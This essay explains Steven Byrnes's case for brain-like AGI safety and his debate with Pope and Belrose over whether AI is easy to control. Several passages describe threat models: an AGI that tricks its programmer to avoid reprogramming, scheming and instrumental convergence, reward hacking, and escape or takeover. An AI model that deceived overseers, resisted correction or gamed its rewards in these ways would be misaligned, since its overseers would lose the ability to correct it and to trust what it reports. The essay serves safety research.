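# Steven Byrnes on brain-like AGI and whether AI will keep the human-like dispositions it learns from text

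## What is brain-like AGI, and where would its goals come from?

Steven Byrnes is a physicist by training who has worked since 2021 on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do unaided what people and whole societies can do. He is a research fellow at the Astera Institute, a California foundation. His central claim is that AGI will get its abilities and goals from trial, error and reward, as he thinks the human brain does, rather than from imitating human text.

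The claim matters because today's chatbots imitate human text. They are mostly polite and mostly do what people ask, and many people take this as a sign that more capable systems will behave well too. If Byrnes is right, this good behaviour doesn't show that AGI will behave well, because it comes from one way of building AI and AGI will be built in another. Byrnes studies what he calls brain-like AGI, which would work by the same learning principles as the human brain. Nobody has built it, and he doesn't want anyone to build it yet. He treats it as a scenario to plan for, and he wishes researchers would stop working out the details of the brain's learning algorithms until safety research has caught up.

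### How language models and reward-driven agents learn

A large language model (LLM) starts as a neural network with random weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the network receives passages of mostly human-written text and predicts each next word or part of a word. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct prediction more likely. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the network can continue almost any text much as a person would.

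Developers then train the network further. Much of this training is reinforcement learning (RL), which makes actions more likely when they lead to a higher numerical reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second network learns to predict which answers they prefer, and its prediction serves as the reward. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from an automated check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Both methods start with a network that already writes like a person.

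RL can also start from scratch. Byrnes classifies the brain as a form of actor-critic model-based RL. In this kind of system, a learned world model predicts the results of actions. A planner, the "actor", proposes courses of action and runs them through the model. A learned value function, the "critic", estimates how much reward each course would bring in the long run. After the agent acts, the reward function, which is the code or mechanism that determines reward, provides the actual reward.

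The agent learns when the critic's estimate differs from the outcome. Suppose the critic estimates that a position in a game will yield 5 more points. The agent moves, collects 1 point at once, and reaches a position where the critic's estimate is 7. The old estimate was too low by 1 + 7 − 5 = 3, so the critic raises it, and the planner becomes slightly more likely to choose that move. In symbols, the error is r + γV(s′) − V(s), where r is the reward received, V is the critic's estimate for the old situation s and the new situation s′, and γ is a discount on later rewards (here set to 1). The activity of some dopamine neurons closely tracks this error, as Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* recounts, so Byrnes is not alone in linking brains to RL.

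In an artificial agent of this type, people write the reward function. The agent learns its value function and uses it to choose plans.

### The brain as Byrnes describes it

Byrnes set out the full picture in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), a series of fifteen posts that runs to 225 pages as a PDF. He revised it throughout in January 2026 and listed the main changes in *A new version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety” is out!*

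Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. In his second post, *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, he proposes that one part, more than 90% of the brain by volume, starts out emitting signals no more useful than chance and becomes useful only through learning within the individual's lifetime. He calls this part the Learning Subsystem. It consists mainly of the cortex, along with the striatum, hippocampus, amygdala and cerebellum. In his view, genes supply its learning rules, large-scale wiring and settings such as learning rates, much as an engineer specifies a network before training it, but not the content.

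The rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. It works from birth and holds specific evolved instructions, such as which muscles to contract to vomit. Mice apparently have a brainstem circuit that detects an expanding dark blob overhead and makes them run, without help from the cortex. The Steering Subsystem also supplies reward. In the third post, *Two subsystems*, Byrnes suggests that a squirrel's cortex and a human's run vaguely similar learning algorithms but end up doing different things because the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts while the human's might reward high social status. He admits that he is oversimplifying.

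Each brain builds its own concepts, so evolution could not have specified which neurons will stand for "debt" or "friend", and it is unclear how evolved circuitry could reward anything to do with them. Byrnes proposes that a layer of learned predictors, perhaps hundreds or thousands of them, sits between the two subsystems. When somebody thinks of eating sweets, the cortex produces the thought, and each predictor estimates one thing that the Steering Subsystem is about to register, such as a sweet taste, tears, or how good the outcome will be overall (this last predictor is the critic). The Steering Subsystem has no access to the thought itself. It combines the predictions with what it senses directly, such as hunger, to evaluate the thought as good or bad. If the evaluation is good, the thought stays in mind and can start moving muscles; otherwise another thought replaces it.

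Byrnes concludes from this that every human desire, including compassion and the sense of justice, comes directly or indirectly from the Steering Subsystem's reward. His example from AI is MuZero, a program by the AI company DeepMind that learned chess, Go and video games by planning with a model it had built. He says that if its reward were fixed at zero, it would act at random forever and never start fighting for justice. That seems right for a learner that starts from random weights and has only reward to guide its choices. But it does not cover an LLM that has only been pretrained, which can write a kind letter without ever having received a reward. Byrnes regards imitation as an entirely different kind of learning.

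The biological argument rests on studies of rodents. Researchers have found small groups of cells in the hypothalamus that orchestrate aggression, and have been equally successful at finding groups that orchestrate parenting and sociability. Byrnes fully expects the same to be true of humans. This seems very likely for parental care, but a mouse tending her pups is very different from a person holding views on justice.

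He also appeals to Hume's law, the principle that statements about what is the case cannot by themselves imply what ought to be. He argues that a cortex that only learns to predict its sensory inputs learns only what is the case, so the "ought" must come from elsewhere. Byrnes concedes that some people reject the law. The problem is how far the law applies, rather than its logic.

It governs which claims follow logically from others, but we can learn what causes a brain to want things only from evidence about brains.

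High-functioning sociopaths are stronger evidence for Byrnes's view. They can answer quiz questions about honour and ethics correctly and carry out elaborate plans without being motivated by ethics. So general intelligence does not by itself produce moral motivation, whichever part of the brain that motivation comes from.

### Who disagrees about learning from scratch

Byrnes is unsure how many neuroscientists share his view of the cortex, because he finds that few have asked the question. He counts the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly as a supporter, and probably Jeff Hawkins, an engineer who writes about the brain. He counts most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, as opponents, along with the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum. They think evolution gave the mind innate modules for particular kinds of problems, so less of what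 the mind does would come from a general learning algorithm.

Proponents of "evolutionary pretraining" accept that the cortex learns but think evolution gave it a head start, so that it resembles an already trained network. Horses can walk within an hour of birth, which seems to support this view. Byrnes answers that the brainstem could be controlling this early walking, and he complains that Tony Zador's 2019 critique of pure learning never considers that the cortex and brainstem might differ in how much evolution built into them.

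The evidence on newborns gives his hypothesis some support but is not conclusive. Blumberg and Adolph argued in 2023 that the cortex does not control eye, face, head or limb movements at birth and takes over slowly during the first year and beyond. But such studies are hard to interpret, because a three-month-old has already had some 4 million waking seconds in which to learn, and researchers still dispute whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue. Byrnes also points to the cerebellum's 50 billion granule cells. A genome of less than a gigabyte could hardly specify every connection among them, and if the local wiring is random, the cells that receive their signals have to learn what those signals mean. He is confident mostly because explanations he builds on the hypothesis keep working out, which is weaker evidence for readers who do not share his taste in explanations.

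This dispute matters less for AGI itself than for comparisons between humans and LLMs. Either way, programmers who start an RL agent from random weights know that it contains no evolved kindness. If evolution pretrained the cortex, then a human is something like a pretrained network that goes through decades of reward and keeps part of what it started with, which is roughly what optimists hope LLMs will do. The comparison gives them no support if the cortex learns from scratch.

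### What goes in the reward function

The source code of a brain-like AGI will have a slot for the reward function, and the programmers can put anything in that slot. Byrnes expects the wrong code to produce an AGI that is callously indifferent to human welfare, and he says "no one knows" what the right code is.

Hawkins, whose writing helped shape Byrnes's two-part picture, sees no such danger. He argues that reverse-engineering the cortex is safe because a cortex by itself has no more goals than a map does. Byrnes replies that the plan has always been to build a working AGI, which needs some source of reward as well as a cortex, and that Hawkins says little about how to design that source.

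Byrnes thinks that developers, left to themselves, will include the drives that intelligence requires, such as curiosity and perhaps an urge to attend to human speech. They will leave out the social instincts, because nobody knows how the brain implements them and an AGI can do without them. Then they will add the obvious measure of whatever they want done, such as a bank account balance for an AI meant to make money. He believes this would work until the AI became competent enough to borrow the money or hack the bank's website.

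A kinder-sounding reward does not remove the problem. In *The technical alignment problem*, the tenth post, Byrnes describes two ways it can fail. The reward function may reward something other than what the designers intended, a failure of "outer alignment", or the value function that the agent learns may not match the reward function, a failure of "inner alignment". An AGI would understand what its designers meant, but that would not by itself make it share their goals. Byrnes borrows a thought experiment from the blogger Scott Alexander to illustrate this. If aliens proved that they had created humanity and had meant people to eat their own children, people would understand the intention and fight the aliens.

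RL researchers constantly run into misdirected rewards, yet their field flourishes. Byrnes explains why with the boat-racing game Coast Runners, in which an AI learned to rack up points by spinning in circles instead of following the course as its makers wanted. Programmers fix such problems through what he calls "the usual agent debugging loop". They train the agent and watch what it does. If it does the wrong thing, they turn it off, change the reward function or the training environment, and try again. They might reward the boat for passing waypoints along the course, or delete the green blocks that gave it points. If the boat then found a way to exploit the waypoints, they could fix that in another round.

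All this assumes that the agent does nothing about the programmers. A boat that knows only its game cannot. An agent that plans in the real world can, because the programmers are part of the world it models. Byrnes imagines an AGI with the goal of curing cancer that sees its programmer opening her laptop to reprogram it:

1. The planner proposes to let her go ahead.
2. The world model predicts that the reprogrammed AGI will not work on cancer, which makes a cure less likely.
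3. The critic rates the plan as bad, and the AGI drops it.
4. The planner proposes to trick her, so that the work can continue. The critic rates this as good, and the AGI starts to fill in the details.

These steps don't require malice or a love of life. Byrnes compares the skill involved to packing a lunch in case the cafeteria is closed. Staying in operation helps with almost any future goal, as do money, influence and extra copies of oneself. Safety researchers call this pattern instrumental convergence. An AGI in this position might well scheme, which means behaving well to serve hidden goals that it would pursue once it safely could, so the programmers would see nothing to debug.

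The argument depends on what Byrnes calls consequentialism, which means choosing actions by searching for whatever brings about a desired future state. He does not think an AGI must choose all its actions this way, since humans also have other kinds of preference and still developed science and a global economy. But he argues that an AGI with no consequentialist preferences would achieve little, and that a less cautious company would soon outcompete its makers.

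Byrnes therefore predicts that RL will produce better demonstrations and larger profits for quite a while, and that the danger will arrive suddenly once agents can plan around correction. This is hard to test early, because years of successful debugging would be only weak evidence against it. The suddenness is the more doubtful part, since an agent of middling skill should sometimes try to avoid a correction and fail, which would warn its programmers. They could still respond badly, by training away the failed attempts without removing the motive behind them.

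### Controlled AGI and social-instinct AGI

In *Two paths forward*, the twelfth post in his series, Byrnes describes two broad lines of research into how designers might shape an AGI's goals. On the "controlled AGI" path, designers decide what the AGI should try to do, such as invent a better solar cell without catastrophic side effects. They then use rewards, interpretability tools (methods for reading a network's internal workings) and other techniques to give it that aim. On the "social-instinct AGI" path, they work out the innate drives behind human moral feeling and build an edited version into the AGI. They would then base their confidence in the AGI on knowing where its goals came from, even though they would have no precise list of those goals.

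He is somewhat more hopeful about social instincts, because humans do sometimes behave altruistically, while there is no natural example of a controlled AGI. He wants work on both approaches, partly because each could support the other. Editing some of the instincts seems possible. He thinks separate circuits produce compassion for friends and pleasure in others' misfortune, so designers could strengthen the first and weaken the second, though he calls the side effects a bit of a mess. Any such AGI would also differ from every human in some respects, so the existence of decent people would not prove that it was safe.

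A loving upbringing would not replace the instincts. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees in human families, sometimes with gruesome results. Byrnes also expects brain-like AGI to have continual learning, meaning lasting, cumulative learning while in use. For him, this involves changing the network's weights, not only its notes. Such an AGI would keep adapting to the real world long after its makers stopped choosing its experiences, as grown children do after moving to a distant city. He grants that childhood still matters, especially if an AGI takes irreversible actions early on.

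Much of his research is about the drives themselves. In two posts from 2025 he described "Sympathy Reward", roughly the good or bad feeling one person gets from another's joy or pain, and "Approval Reward", the good feeling of having other people's approval. He connects sympathy with dehumanization as well as compassion, and approval with status-seeking as well as the enforcement of norms, so copying these drives faithfully into an AGI would also copy some human faults. The drives respond to what a person is thinking about, whereas the "behaviorist" rewards that are standard in RL depend only on outward behaviour and its results.

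*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* discusses how to write such drives into source code and what would determine which virtues an AGI took pride in. A child may become proud of knowing a lot about Disney princesses because older children they admire care about the princesses, or because a love of the films has gradually become part of the child's self-image. Byrnes thinks this second, "desire-first" pathway helps make some people want to find out the truth and share it, a trait that designers may want in an AGI.

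Byrnes is unsure of his forecast. In January 2026 he expected superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, but said it might take longer or come sooner. The lower figure is more plausible if engineers need to copy only the brain's learning algorithm and not everything an adult brain has learned. Similarly, many people can train an image classifier, though nobody can explain what each of its millions of weights does. Byrnes thinks a competent researcher might find the minimum set of drives in only a couple of tries, or might find the task very hard, and he allows a couple more years for scaling and debugging. He guesses that by then the world will already have enough chips and electricity to run the equivalent of hundreds of millions of brain-like AGIs.

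## What did Byrnes say against "AI is easy to control"?

Byrnes thinks nobody knows how to write a reward function that would make an AGI kind. In late 2023 Quintin Pope, a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and Nora Belrose, of the non-profit research group EleutherAI, published the essay "AI is easy to control". They argued that developers already have better tools for shaping an AI than parents have for shaping a child, and put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%.

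### The case for easy control

Parents cannot see or alter the connections in a child's brain. They set an example, reward and punish without being sure it will work, yet most children grow up reasonably decent. Developers, by contrast, can read every weight in a network and adjust all of them at once.

They do this by gradient descent. The training program scores the network's output with a number called the loss, L, which is higher for worse outputs. For each weight w, it calculates ∂L/∂w, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. It then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, from w to w − η·∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. Pope and Belrose call a system that allows this a "white box" and call the human brain a "black box".

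"AI is easy to control" argues that gradient descent would also remove a hidden plot. An AI secretly planning to kill its makers needs circuitry to do the planning, and gradient descent can repurpose that circuitry to improve performance directly. Developers also control everything the AI sees or reads. They can put it in simulated situations, reset its memory and repeat an experiment exactly, which no psychologist can do with a person.

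The rest of Pope and Belrose's case is about values. Nearly everyone in a society shares its basic values, and children learn them within a few years, so these values cannot be very complicated. The text LLMs learn from is full of them, and LLMs can already judge the ethics of complex actions. They therefore expect an AI to learn morality before it becomes powerful enough to do great harm, and then to want help staying moral. Each generation of controllable AIs could help control the next, even when AIs far exceed human ability.

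The argument about hidden plots works best when plotting makes the AI do worse in training. If an AI behaves perfectly in training because it is waiting for a better moment, changing its final aim would hardly alter the loss, so gradient descent has little to act on. Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher who commented under Byrnes's reply, agreed that gradient descent makes it harder for a network to retain reasoning that does not help it in training. But he worried that work can look good to human evaluators without being good. An AI that learned to slip subtle errors past its evaluators would score higher, and training would strengthen the habit.

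The step from one generation to the next is also doubtful. Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, accepted it provided each generation really shares the aims of the one before. Developers might achieve something weaker, such as enough monitoring to get useful work from an AI they do not trust. That would not carry over to AIs doing tasks too hard for a human to check. Marks said that without a concrete proposal for this step, a risk below 1% didn't seem right to him.

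### What if someone builds a dangerous AI anyway?

Byrnes (2023) gave four replies in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. Two of them are his main reasons for being much more pessimistic than Pope and Belrose. He expects someone to build a dangerous AI even if safe ones are easy to build, and he thinks "AI is easy to control" applies only to AI trained much like current LLMs. He called the other two replies, about white boxes and children, "more nitpicky".

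Byrnes considers a catastrophic takeover likely even if there is an easy technical way to keep AI under control, because people may not use it. Someone who badly wants cheap solar cells, victory in a war or a famous research result may decide that the best way to get it is to build an AI strongly directed at the same goal. Others may think it unethical to build only obedient minds, trust a safeguard that does not work, or regard AI as the next step in evolution. A few will build a dangerous AI to see what happens, like the person behind ChaosGPT, an AI agent instructed to destroy humanity. Byrnes expects such an AI to escape human control permanently if it is capable enough and its goal is stronger than its habits of obedience.

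Well-behaved AIs might still stop it. Byrnes says this depends on regulation and whether attack is easier than defence, among other things, and that reasonable people can disagree. He leans towards thinking that humanity would not survive, and he does not see how anyone could think it through and arrive at a risk of only 1%.

Belrose answered that the 1% figure leaves out "misuse-flavored" failures. She added that good people have kept bad people more or less under control for millennia. She called this strong evidence that good AIs could do the same with rogue AIs. She weakly expected defenders to have the advantage, mainly because power tends to become centralised. A commenter objected that the slave trade and the Spanish conquests were hardly successes for good people.

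The precedent is also weaker than Belrose suggests for another reason. Police can restrain criminals because criminals are no cleverer than other people and have far fewer resources, and nobody knows whether that would be true of rogue AIs. Belrose also defines the risk more narrowly, but Byrnes would not call most of his cases misuse. If someone ignores good practice and loses control of an AI without meaning any harm, he regards it as an accident. So even if Pope and Belrose are right about AIs that careful people train, the total risk could be much higher than 1%. This reply does not count against their technical claim, which Byrnes was granting for the sake of argument.

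### White boxes and black boxes

Byrnes and Belrose had argued about the term "white box" a couple of months earlier, and Byrnes was tired of the argument. Fields use the term differently, so he proposed that everyone drop it and agree on two plain facts.

LLMs are harder to explain than aeroplanes but easier to inspect and change than brains, and Byrnes thinks neither fact should by itself make anyone hopeful or worried. If an aeroplane tends to pitch left in thin air, its designers can probably work out why fairly quickly. If an LLM reliably answers "apple" to some prompt, a satisfying explanation of why it did not answer "banana" might take decades of work. But anyone who trains an LLM can look at any of its billions of weights and run gradient descent on them, which nobody can do to a mouse's brain, let alone a person's.

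Pope and Belrose seem to accept both facts. In *quick takes on ai is easy to control*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected that having the weights is very different from understanding them. Pope replied in a comment that "white box" had almost nothing to do with understanding. He meant that gradient descent controls a system better than rewards and punishments from outside do, even if the person using it has no idea how the system works. Belrose had similarly told Byrnes that attempts to decipher networks had done little for alignment compared with gradient-based methods such as RLHF.

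The writer Kaj Sotala questioned one of the two facts. He thought that in less than a decade, researchers might have a fairly rigorous way to explain an LLM's choice of "apple". Still, most of this dispute was about a word. The remaining question is whether developers can safely steer something they do not understand, and that depends on what they score. Marks gave the example of an AI that knows its reward comes from a thumbs-up button, which is pressed during training whenever the user is happy. Gradient descent could produce an AI that cares about the user or one that cares about the button, and developers cannot tell which they have from access to the weights alone.

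### Why most children turn out kind

Pope and Belrose were impressed by how well crude parenting works. Byrnes thinks they give parents too much credit. He says children mostly become kind because evolution gave them drives to be sociable, fit in and imitate people they admire. To him, saying that parents shape children into kind adults sounds almost as absurd as saying that parents shape them into adults with four-chambered hearts. He accepts that parents can do great damage, for instance through malnutrition, isolation or lead dust.

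Byrnes bases his view partly on research into heredity. Twin and adoption studies usually find that growing up in the same home does little to make adults' personalities alike. But most of these studies compare fairly ordinary homes in the same society, so they cannot show how much of a person's morality comes from the society as a whole. People plainly do learn their religion and manners from those around them. Marks pointed out that children also grow up among many other people of about equal ability, and benefit from cooperating with them. An AI that grew up mostly among other AIs might learn to care about AIs in the same way.

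Byrnes estimates that the drives behind compassion would fill perhaps hundreds of lines of simplified computer code. Pope and Belrose took the simplicity of human drives as good news. Byrnes could not see why it would help, since nobody knew what the simple solution was. Sotala suggested that if the drives are simple, researchers who can experiment on an AI and look inside it should need less trial and error to reproduce them. That is reasonable, but it is a forecast about research nobody has done yet.

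Byrnes argued that RLHF does not copy innate drives either, because it trains an LLM to satisfy the adult preferences of the people who compare its answers. He thinks the innate drive behind laughter, for example, involves hormone levels and obscure signals in the hypothalamus, which have little in common with an adult's sense of humour. RLHF can therefore capture some of that sense of humour without capturing any of the drive. Byrnes did not offer this as an argument for doom, and said he might even agree that RLHF captures adult preferences well.

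Byrnes later returned to these drives in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*. He lists several intuitions that make people doubt the danger, including the feeling that kindness and deference come naturally. People have good reason to feel this about each other, since nearly everyone they meet has the same social drives, but they would have much less reason to feel it about an AI without those drives.

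### Does the argument apply to other kinds of AI?

Pope and Belrose repeatedly used the behaviour of current LLMs as evidence about powerful future AI. Byrnes's reply, the most important one for his wider case, is that this evidence is worthless if the future AI is brain-like, because two algorithms can both count as AI and have essentially nothing in common. He asked Pope and Belrose to state clearly that they would disavow the essay if the most powerful AI turned out to be trained in a meaningfully different way from current LLMs.

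Byrnes wanted "AI is easy to control" to state that its arguments assume future AI will be trained much like current LLMs. Some people are trying to build quite different kinds of AI, and he thought they were reading the essay as confirmation that their work was nearly free of risk. He did not ask for a concession that such AI would be hard to control, but he thought that arguing it would be easy required a new essay. He said that if future AI is trained much like current LLMs, many of the essay's optimistic arguments seemed plausible to him, as did many pessimistic arguments, and he left that debate to others.

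Belrose refused in a comment under Byrnes's post. Speaking only for herself, she wrote, "I flatly deny that our arguments depend on AGI being anything like an LLM." She said the arguments hold in a very wide range of cases, provided that developers align the AI with gradient descent or something similar, not just with rewards and punishments. She thought even developers who could only write instructions for an AI would be better off than parents, because the developers could run many controlled experiments. She did not see why any of the differences Byrnes had listed between brains and LLMs mattered for safety.

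Byrnes's examples show what does and does not carry over.

**Secret desires.** "AI is easy to control" argues that gradient descent would remove an AI's secret plan. Byrnes concludes that this argument does not apply to brains, since a person can want something for years, never act on it, and think millions of other thoughts without the brain erasing the desire. He is less sure why, but guesses that brain-like agents revise their desires mainly by temporal-difference (TD) learning, which he considers much cruder than gradient descent.

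In TD learning, a critic corrects its estimates when events turn out better or worse than predicted. A clerk might dream for twenty years of emptying the till and moving to Brazil, a plan his brain rates highly. If he never tries it, he never finds out that Brazil is lonely or that the police are waiting, so nothing corrects the rating. When other things go better or worse than he expected, the resulting signal is about those things, and nothing searches his brain for circuits that might cause trouble later.

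Belrose found the example confusing. She asked why anyone would expect the human reward system to overwrite every secret desire, and how Byrnes knew that it wasn't doing so. The first question is close to Byrnes's own point, because he used the brain as an example of a learner that doesn't remove such desires. Her better answer is that developers would have more power over an artificial agent than a brain has over itself. Engineers normally train artificial critics with gradient descent too, so the two methods differ less in software than Byrnes's guess suggests. But in TD learning, gradient descent only fits the critic to an updated estimate of future reward. To remove a hidden desire, developers would first have to detect it, so that they could use a loss that rises when it is present.

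**Private thinking.** Byrnes pointed out that a person can work out something important about string theory just by lying in bed and thinking. Controlling what an AI sees would therefore give developers only limited control over what it comes to believe. Belrose called this a weak argument. Byrnes had not denied that developers fully control an AI's inputs, and she thought that control mattered a lot even if the AI spent a long time thinking unsupervised. Developers could also interrupt the thinking, make the AI explain itself in ordinary language, or return it to an earlier state. Her answer is mostly convincing, because nobody has this kind of control over a person thinking in bed. But making the AI explain itself helps only if the explanation is honest.

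A brain-like AGI would change its own weights as it worked. Byrnes says that once it had read the morning newspaper, every earlier experiment on it would be invalid, "or at least, open to question", because it would no longer be the AI the developers had tested.

Belrose proposed including the learning in the experiments by letting the AI learn for a while in various environments and observing what happens. She granted that this kind of training is less stable, but argued that the instability damages abilities as well as good behaviour. Byrnes would need to show that it damages good behaviour significantly more, and in ways that developers would fail to notice during testing. Sotala also thought Byrnes had gone too far. He said that if researchers had watched his mind for a year, his reading one newspaper would not make all their predictions useless. First understanding how much AGI might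 change the world had not altered how he walked or brushed his teeth.

Byrnes agreed that the newspaper would probably be harmless, but said the right question is whether values can change over years. He imagined a catalogue of people whom an employer could clone instantly. He thinks many employers would order a bright, conscientious generalist rather than an expert and let that person learn the job, because no catalogue could list every combination of skills, such as knowledge of Florida's zoning laws, anti-lock brakes and hurricane preparation. He expects AIs to spread into countless such jobs and never stop learning, so he distrusts any plan that tests them once in a standard way.

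That is a good argument against relying on a single test, but developers could save copies of an AI as it learned, test each one and go back to an earlier copy if something went wrong. This would cost money and might miss slow changes, and a company in a hurry might not bother. The AI's ability to learn would make safety harder to maintain, but Belrose's tools would still be of some use.

After pretraining, an LLM outputs the text it predicts. Byrnes thinks a brain has separate machinery for expecting and wanting, so it can predict what another person will say without any urge to say it. He expects the source code of a brain-like AGI to contain the same separation.

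Belrose denied that the distinction is clean, because people mix up their beliefs and desires all the time. Sotala gave the examples of a police officer under extreme stress who has focused on the possibility of shooting and may fire after the suspect has surrendered, and a frightened driver who may steer straight into the obstacle he is staring at. Sotala thinks much of what people do consists of predicting how someone like them would behave. Byrnes answered that the safety of an AI depends on its whole algorithm, so knowing that one part resembles an LLM is not very useful. He fears that someone will decide LLMs are safe, add open-ended reinforcement learning in the real world to make one more powerful, and never check whether the reasons for calling it safe still hold.

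These examples show that the two systems interact in people, but they can still be separate. For example, a man can fully expect a tax bill without wanting one. The separation also matters for safety, despite Belrose's doubts. Training a plain LLM to predict kind replies also trains it to produce them, since prediction and production are the same operation. If an agent has a separate critic, getting better at predicting kindness might only teach it what kind people do.

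### What an AI learns first

Soares made a similar complaint, that Pope and Belrose had confused an AI that can work out what people want with an AI that cares about it. Pope replied in a comment on *quick takes on ai is easy to control* that this was a misreading. He said they had argued that human values are easy for a network to learn and to connect to its decisions, so an AI should end up aligned before it becomes capable enough to destroy civilisation. He also rejected Soares's comparisons with evolution, because evolution and machine learning produce their results through different causes, and he thought one gave almost no basis for conclusions about the other.

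In essays from spring 2023 such as *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope had argued that the right comparison for training an AI is what a person learns in one lifetime. He thinks human values form much as a deep network learns, with experience and some fairly simple innate rewards producing a rich set of adult values. Byrnes, who thinks the cortex learns from scratch, agrees with much of this.

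Pope and Byrnes disagree about how much depends on the particular rewards. Pope finds the similarity between brains and neural networks encouraging. He argues that if simple rewards and clumsy parents produce mostly decent people, developers with better tools should be able to produce decent AI. Byrnes thinks people's decency depends on what evolution put into the rewards. He illustrated this to another commenter with AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go at a superhuman level. If its makers had reversed the sign of the reward, the same network with the same starting weights would have become superhumanly good at losing.

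Pope's argument about the order of learning seems strongest for LLMs, which take in an enormous amount of moral language before anyone trains them to act. A brain-like AGI might encounter the same ideas just as early, but whether they influenced its decisions would depend on its reward, and the essay doesn't show that developers would choose a reward that gave them that influence. Belrose is right that developers of such an AI would still have gradient access, saved copies and repeatable experiments, but Byrnes is also right that the good behaviour of LLMs would be little evidence of how it would behave.

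Pope had estimated the risk at around 5% in March 2023, so the joint essay's 1% was more optimistic, though the two figures may not cover the same dangers. In February 2024 he and Belrose published another optimistic essay, which disputed the argument that training is likely to produce schemers. It is unclear whether either has changed position since.

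## Why does Byrnes expect reward to displace what AI learns from human text?

In 2023 Byrnes left the dangers of LLMs for other people to work on. He still does no research on LLMs and expects AGI to come from a different kind of AI. But in *Foom & Doom 2* (June 2025) and *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), he argued that LLMs would become dangerous too if developers turned them into artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far exceeds what people and whole societies can do. He thinks that by then reinforcement learning would outweigh the human-like dispositions that LLMs learn in pretraining. This idea can be called the override claim, though Byrnes doesn't use that name.

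Byrnes agrees with most safety researchers that today's LLMs, such as Anthropic's Claude, seem basically nice, and he finds it implausible that this is a front for secret plotting. He uses "ruthless sociopath" to describe a future AI that lies, cheats and steals whenever it gains by doing so, and does not care whether anyone lives or dies. So he has to explain why the niceness is real now and why it would not last.

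### Imitation and consequentialism

If an AI founds a company and runs it well for years, something must explain how it finds the right actions, since random ones would almost never produce a working company. Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice. One is imitative learning, where the AI does what a skilled human would do in the same situation. The other is consequentialism, where it searches for actions that lead to a result it wants.

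For current LLMs, Byrnes says the explanation is 99% imitation. He had told Pope and Belrose that an LLM outputs what it predicts, so it imitates people without any desire to. LLMs pick up kind habits along with competent ones because the same text contains both.

People also imitate, but in Byrnes's view only when they want to. A teenager may take up skateboarding because somebody she admires has started, and lose interest if somebody she despises has. In another of his examples, a man named Ahmed queues for ice cream. An observer without social drives learns that queueing leads to ice cream, and will join the queue if she likes ice cream, but watching Ahmed doesn't make her care whether he gets any. Byrnes thinks a brain-like AGI would by default see everybody the way this observer sees Ahmed.

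Byrnes notes that LLMs don't always generalise as people do, which is why users can trick them into ignoring their safety training and why an early Bing chatbot made death threats. He also notes that much of their training text is fiction or raw data, but he still thinks imitation is the right starting point.

A commenter asked for the argument that there are only two explanations. Byrnes conceded that conventional programming can also do impressive things, but he doubts that it leads to ASI. He said that if there were another promising approach, lots of people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. That is a fair guess about current research, but weak grounds for ruling out every other design.

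The commenter suggested that an LLM could think for a long time, write up its best and kindest conclusions, and train on them. Byrnes expects that some mistakes would get into the training material, and that training on them would make the model more confident in them. The next round would build on those mistakes, and the model would get stupider. He acknowledged that if he is wrong, it might be good news.

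### How much of an LLM's ability comes from reward?

Byrnes supports his 99% with what he calls a "somewhat-made-up" example of asking an LLM for a difficult mathematical proof. He guesses the chance of a correct answer at each stage of training. His guesses can be converted into bits, where each bit is a doubling of the chance.

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof | Bits added |
| --- | --- | --- |
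| Random weights | 1 in 10^50 | |
| After pretraining | 0.1% | about 156 |
| After RLHF | 1% | about 3.3 |
| After RLVR | 30% | about 4.9 |

Pretraining multiplies the chance by 10^47, which is about 156 bits (log₂(10^47)). That is roughly 95% of the total of about 164 bits. This is a little less than 99%, but it supports his point if the guesses are anywhere near right.

He gave a similar estimate to the podcaster Liron Shapira in *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly* (2026). According to one paper, when a model gets an answer on its first try after RLVR, the version without RLVR usually gets it within a thousand tries. A thousandfold improvement is about ten bits, compared with hundreds or thousands from pretraining. Byrnes wasn't sure how far to trust papers from outside the AI companies. He also thinks RLVR changes the weights less than the amount of computation it uses would suggest,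 because the model may work for minutes before learning whether one answer is right, whereas in pretraining it learns from every word.

The number of bits depends heavily on the starting point. A network that picks each word at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 has only a 1 in 10^50 chance of producing a given string of ten words. Real proofs are much longer, so a more realistic calculation would give pretraining an even larger share of the credit, but much of that credit would be for spelling and grammar. And users care a great deal about the improvement from 1% to 30%.

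The number of bits RL adds to an LLM's abilities is also a poor measure of how much it changes the LLM's motives. If an honest proof and a trick that fools the checker are equally likely at first, a reward that settles the choice between them supplies only one bit. RL could therefore change an LLM's character a lot while adding little to its abilities, so the small share of RL is less reassuring about current LLMs than Byrnes takes it to be.

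### What each stage of training selects for

Byrnes drew three pie charts to show how an LLM's behaviour might change. They illustrate his view and contain no measurements.

The first pie chart shows an LLM's behaviour after pretraining. A large slice is nice behaviour that stays nice when circumstances change, because niceness in human text usually does. A much smaller slice is nice behaviour that would turn into betrayal given the opportunity. The rest is incoherent, grumpy or otherwise unhelpful.

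In the second chart, RLHF has removed most of the unhelpful behaviour. People rating the answers prefer nice ones but cannot tell lasting niceness from feigned niceness, so both slices grow in proportion. If lasting niceness was ten times as common as feigned niceness before RLHF, it still is afterwards. Byrnes thinks this was roughly the state of LLMs in 2024.

The third chart shows the effect of RLVR, which rewards success by any means. The feigned slice grows and everything else shrinks. Byrnes describes this as an exchange rate, in which developers gain competence but end up with a worse ratio. They can worsen the ratio less for the same gain by fixing training tasks that a model can pass by cheating, but he does not know whether they can avoid worsening it entirely.

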